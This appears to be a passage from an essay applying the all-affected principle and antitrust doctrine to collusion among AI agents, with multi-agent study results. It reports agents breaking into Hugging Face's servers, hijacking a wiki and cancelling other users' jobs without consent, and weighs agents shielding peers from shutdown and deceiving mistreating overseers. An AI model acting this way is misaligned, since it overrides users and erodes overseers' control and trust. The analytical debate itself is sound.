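| Mitchell, Agle and Wood: power, legitimacy, urgency | Little power alone | All three | Legitimate and urgent, power varies | Neither power nor urgency |
| Phillips: fairness among participants | Yes, from the landlord | Yes | No | No |
| Goodin: possibly affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
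| Subjected | Only if "pay or leave" counts as an order | No, she gives the orders | No | Disputed |

The claim of the person born in 2100 is the most disputed. Lagerspetz thinks the all-affected principle can't cover her, because she can't take part in a decision today and anyone who speaks for her does so without her authority. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö goes further and argues that we can't affect people several generations away at all. That is hard to believe in the case of the insulation makers, because their gas would damage Ana's lungs regardless of what had led to her birth.

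On subjection, Gosseries argues in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* that we can't enforce laws on generations that don't overlap with ours. But a child who is five in 2026 will be 79 in 2100, so there will be some overlap, and judges may still be enforcing laws that today's legislators wrote.

For judging collusion, the broad tests include the third baker along with the buyers, and the narrow ones leave out Hugging Face. Part of the trouble is that a right to complain isn't the same as a right to take part. Hugging Face needed agents to stay out of its servers even if a majority would have let them break in, so it didn't need a vote on the question. Goodin (2011) accepts in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy could let anyone vote but would still have to limit what they voted on.

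Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire. When a decision seriously harms people who had no influence over it, somebody should investigate, even if the problem turns out to be a violation of some other right. I think all the broad tests are best used this way. A developer can use them to work out whom to ask about, but a complainant still needs a particular ground, such as ownership of a server or reliance on a monitor's report.

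### The agents themselves

AI agents are the hardest case for these tests. An agent that follows an overseer's instructions resembles a subject more than a renter does, and a decision to retrain or delete an agent affects that agent more than anyone else.

Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg consider both principles in a volume edited by Bowman (2022), *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*. Existing AI systems pursue goals, so they have interests in the thin sense in which a virus has an interest in spreading. If every affected interest counted, viruses would count too. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore say that the all-affected principle should count only interests of a kind worthy of political concern. Many philosophers would limit these to the interests of beings that can feel.

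Being subject to the law could require only legal personality, which a legislature can grant to almost anything and which New Zealand has granted to a river. A stricter standard adds the ability to follow the law, and the strictest also requires the ability to recognise the law's authority as legitimate. In 2022 Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubted that AI could comply with the full range of laws and were unsure whether it would ever recognise legitimate authority. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical, so a lack of moral concepts no longer seems to be the main obstacle, though nobody has shown that anything matters to the agents themselves.

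People were still arguing in 2026 about whether to protect models for their own sake. Supporters say we don't know whether models can suffer, and that some precautions take little effort. Since 2025, for instance, Anthropic has let some of its models end abusive conversations. Critics such as Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, think models only seem conscious and that treating them as conscious will mislead people. Some critics also fear that a model trained to value its own welfare would resist correction.

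If agents do have interests, protecting each other from shutdown could be seen as solidarity, like that of workers, rather than collusion. Workers can strike or argue with a manager who wants to dismiss a colleague, but union membership doesn't entitle them to falsify safety records. Similarly, an agent's interests might make it wrong to replace the agent carelessly, and might entitle its colleagues to object openly, without entitling them to deceive an honest overseer.

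Concealment would be harder to condemn if the overseer were seriously mistreating agents that could suffer and left them no way to object. People who hid escaped slaves were right to deceive the owners. But the comparison depends on agents having interests like those of the people who escaped, and on the judgement of agents that may be mistaken about whether they do. It is also unclear what an agent loses when it is shut down, and perhaps nobody loses anything if a company stops one copy of a model while a thousand others keep running.

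Because agents are easy to copy, adding their interests to everyone else's is also dangerous. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each had gained one unit of benefit and the victims had lost 500 units in total, the gains would have outweighed the losses. Under this method, a company could change the result of a dispute by running more agents.

### Adding, vetoes and the strongest complaint

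The number of people with claims matters less under other methods of weighing. For example, the agreement to fit filters in the smoky factories ends 2,400 of damage to the neighbours and costs the buyers 750 in total, with no buyer paying more than 10. The firms make no profit with or without the agreement. The same total damage could fall on only ten neighbours or be shared among 2,400.

| Method | Ten neighbours, 240 of damage each | 2,400 neighbours, 1 of damage each |
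|---|---|---|
| Add up gains and losses | Fit filters | Fit filters |
| Let anyone veto a change that hurts them | No filters | No filters |
| Satisfy the strongest individual complaint | Fit filters | No filters |

Adding up gains and losses favours the filters because the neighbours gain 1,650 more than the buyers lose. Part of the method's appeal is that it treats a loss the same way whoever suffers it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to this kind of adding up in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a technician called Jones who is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. If we add up the viewers' small pleasures, enough viewers would justify leaving Jones trapped, but Scanlon thinks no number of viewers could justify it.

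Adding up losses also requires knowing how much each person loses, and people have reason to exaggerate. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a related problem about votes. One proposal is to weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. Another, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A tenant who used most of hers on decisions about rent would have little left for other decisions, so she would have less reason to overstate how much rent mattered to her.

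The choice of whom to include can also determine the method for settling conflicting claims. In the volume Bowman edited, Gustaf Arrhenius imagines "guardian angels" who vote in the interests of future people. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare.

A veto protects people from being used for someone else's gain, but it favours whatever we take as the baseline. If the baseline is smoke, any buyer can block the filters, whereas if it is clean air, any neighbour can block the smoke and therefore the factories. The neighbours could offer the buyers 750 to lift their veto and still be 1,650 better off, but it seems unfair to charge people for not being poisoned. Vetoes work best where everyone already agrees about who owns what. For example, Hugging Face can refuse anyone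 access to its servers without showing that it would lose more than the intruder would gain.

Comparing the strongest complaints gives the right answer about Jones and about the ten neighbours. It is less convincing when 2,400 neighbours each lose 1, because it lets a buyer's loss of 10 outweigh their combined loss of 2,400. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally serious complaints, but that wouldn't help these neighbours, whose individual complaints are smaller than the buyer's.

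The method has a worse problem if we add a third option, in which the firms charge 60 and fit no filters. Suppose each firm has one owner. Competition costs each owner the 800 a day he would have made from the cartel. No buyer or neighbour loses nearly as much under any option, so if we go only by size, the owners have the strongest complaint and we should choose the cartel. The owners had no right to the 800, but to reject their complaint for that reason, we have to decide which losses people had a right to avoid before we compare them.

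### Gains in one market and losses in another

American courts seldom let a firm excuse harm in one market with benefits in another. In the leading case, *U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank* (1963), the second- and third-largest commercial banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to merge. They argued that the merger would let them compete with the big New York banks for very large loans, and that Philadelphia needed a larger bank to bring in business. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments and blocked the merger.

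The Court worried that if gains elsewhere could excuse a merger, every firm in an industry could keep merging until it was as large as the leader. It also thought judges weren't competent to weigh a merger's overall harms and benefits to society. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), it added that Congress should decide whether to sacrifice competition in one part of the economy for more competition in another.

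The Philadelphia merger also raises a question of fairness. A corporation that wanted an enormous loan might have gained from it, while a shopkeeper who wanted a small one would have had fewer banks to choose from. She would have been worse off for somebody else's benefit. But the same thing can happen within a single market under a total welfare standard, so market boundaries are only a rough guide to who loses for whose benefit.

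*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) made the boundary more important. Amex runs a two-sided platform, a business that serves two groups and becomes more valuable to each as more of the other take part. Justia's *Ohio v. American Express Co* (2018) explains that Amex gave cardholders better rewards than its rivals and funded them by charging shops more. Its contracts barred shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards.

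The government showed that shops were paying American Express higher fees. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough to prove harm to competition, because the market included cardholders as well as shops, according to *Market Definition and Anticompetitive Effects in Ohio v. American Express*. Suppose American Express charges a shop $1 more on a purchase and gives the cardholder an extra $0.80 in rewards. The price increase is $1 if we count only the shop, but $0.20 if we count both the shop and the cardholder.

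The Court could say that it was still looking at one market, since Amex sells each transaction to a shop and a cardholder at once. Justice Breyer replied in dissent that the two groups buy different services, which go together as petrol and tyres do. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that scholars have argued about the analysis since. The two-sided calculation also leaves out customers who pay in cash. If shops raise all their prices to cover the fee, these customers bear part of it and get no rewards.

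Dechert's *Supreme Court Rules on Two-Sided Platforms Antitrust Case* (2018) says the ruling covers at least "transactional" platforms, but not every business with two kinds of customer. A marketplace where AI agents hire each other would probably qualify. If its operator raised fees for the agents selling their work, those agents' principals might have to prove harm to buyers and sellers taken together. Renters are in a better position against RealPage because only landlords use its software, and renters get no reward when the rent goes up.

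### Bans and case-by-case review

Courts can avoid much of this weighing by banning a whole type of conduct. American judges condemn price-fixing between competitors under a "per se" rule, without asking whether the price was reasonable. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by looking at the effects of each.

A flat ban will sometimes forbid something useful, while a review takes everyone's time and money and will sometimes reach the wrong answer. Suppose 100 agreements of some type come up. A harmful one costs outsiders 10 and a useful one is worth 20. Reviewing an agreement costs 2, and reviewers get one in ten wrong. The table gives the total cost of each policy, including lost benefits.

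| Policy | 95 harmful, 5 useful | 50 harmful, 50 useful |
|---|---|---|
| Ban them all | 100 | 1,000 |
| Allow them all | 950 | 500 |
| Review each one | 305 | 350 |

A ban is the better rule when nearly all the agreements are harmful, even though it stops five good ones, but review is worth the effort when half are useful. So someone can support a flat ban on price-fixing without believing that every price-fixing agreement does harm. For the same reason, the National Society of Professional Engineers could have been right that some low bids were dangerous and still have deserved to lose its case.

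Firms also find it easier to obey a ban, because they know in advance what it covers. That matters more when software makes the deals. The agents in Anthropic's office marketplace closed 186 deals in a week, and no court could review deals at that rate across an economy. A developer can also test much more easily whether an agent ever discusses future prices with a rival's agent than whether it coordinates only when coordination does more good than harm.

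A ban has to be narrow, though, because banning all messages between agents of different principals would block not only price-fixing but also attempts to share a clinic's calendar.

### When agents coordinate too little

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what people lose when their agents fail to coordinate. It compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could send messages. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings, all involving something the users had to share.

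In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value on average across the scenarios. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. Larger teams often did very little. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

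Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Someone who judges by total value might therefore approve of the interference, but a researcher has a fair complaint if another person's agent cancels her job. Paliskara and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether users had consented, and didn't check its judgements against people's.

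The clinic scenarios show how a measure of success can include an outsider's interests. The calendar was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving someone with a routine appointment. An urgent case counted as a success only if the urgent patient got a visit in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment. When the facts about each case arrived over several calls, a single agent on GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 93% of cases and a team on the same model in 57%.

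More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams that couldn't message each other directly succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could, though both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Clearer instructions helped much more. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Users may be able to keep separate agents without losing much performance.

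These results are a good argument against keeping all agents apart, but they don't support using a single agent for everybody. One agent that set rents for every landlord in a city would probably also do better for its users than a team would. But it would take money from renters who aren't its users, whereas the researchers who share the computing budget are the main people with something to lose.

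Agents can sometimes coordinate without messages or a common agent. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs but often crowded onto the same option. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent got a different number, compared with 6.00 when they got no numbers and 5.12 when all nine got the same number. Agents running on another model, Haiku, chose the same option whatever numbers they got.

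Different numbers help agents spread out, and they could help a cartel in the same way. In the 1950s, American electrical equipment makers took turns winning contracts on a schedule based on the phases of the moon. A rule against messages wouldn't have caught a firm that only checked the schedule before each bid. But a ban on any shared signal would stop the nine agents from dividing up their jobs, so the rule has to depend on what the agents are dividing and who is relying on them not to divide it.

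### Who should judge

The developer can read its agents' messages and retrain them, so it usually knows the most about what they did. It also has the most to lose from admitting a problem. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in the spring of 2026 and that this stayed secret for weeks. Developers should look for harm to outsiders, but outsiders also need a way to complain to someone other than the developer.

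A platform operator can often step in before any damage occurs, when a court would be too slow. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip together, and many of them checked out before reading a message about what one of the users wanted. The researchers reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout while messages were unread. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns respected the user's request, compared with 46% without the rule.

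But an operator that can block a purchase can also favour whoever pays it most, and it may have no reason to notice people who don't use the platform. So operators are well placed to enforce a rule such as "read your messages first", but badly placed to decide whether sellers may agree on a minimum price.

Courts are more independent, and they have to listen to both sides and explain their decisions. They can also examine who promised what to whom. But they act mostly after the harm is done, and only for people with legal standing, which the farmers harmed by Californian smog didn't have. A judge who finds that an agreement hurts small borrowers and helps large ones can't tax the large ones to compensate the small ones.

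A legislature can ban the smoke, compensate the people who pay for the filters, or give workers an exemption that their employers don't get. People who lose from such choices can vote against the politicians who made them. That makes a legislature the best judge of whose losses should count in general, including in disputes like the one over slowing AI development. But it is a poor judge of individual cases, and the companies it regulates can afford more lobbyists than renters can.

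Legislatures also leave out foreigners and future people, who can't vote. Fung and Gray mention a weaker form of influence that could help, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect people outside the usual process. For example, a government considering an exemption for AI companies might have to publish its estimate of the risks to people abroad. Foreigners would still have no vote, but their governments could check the estimate and object before the exemption took effect.
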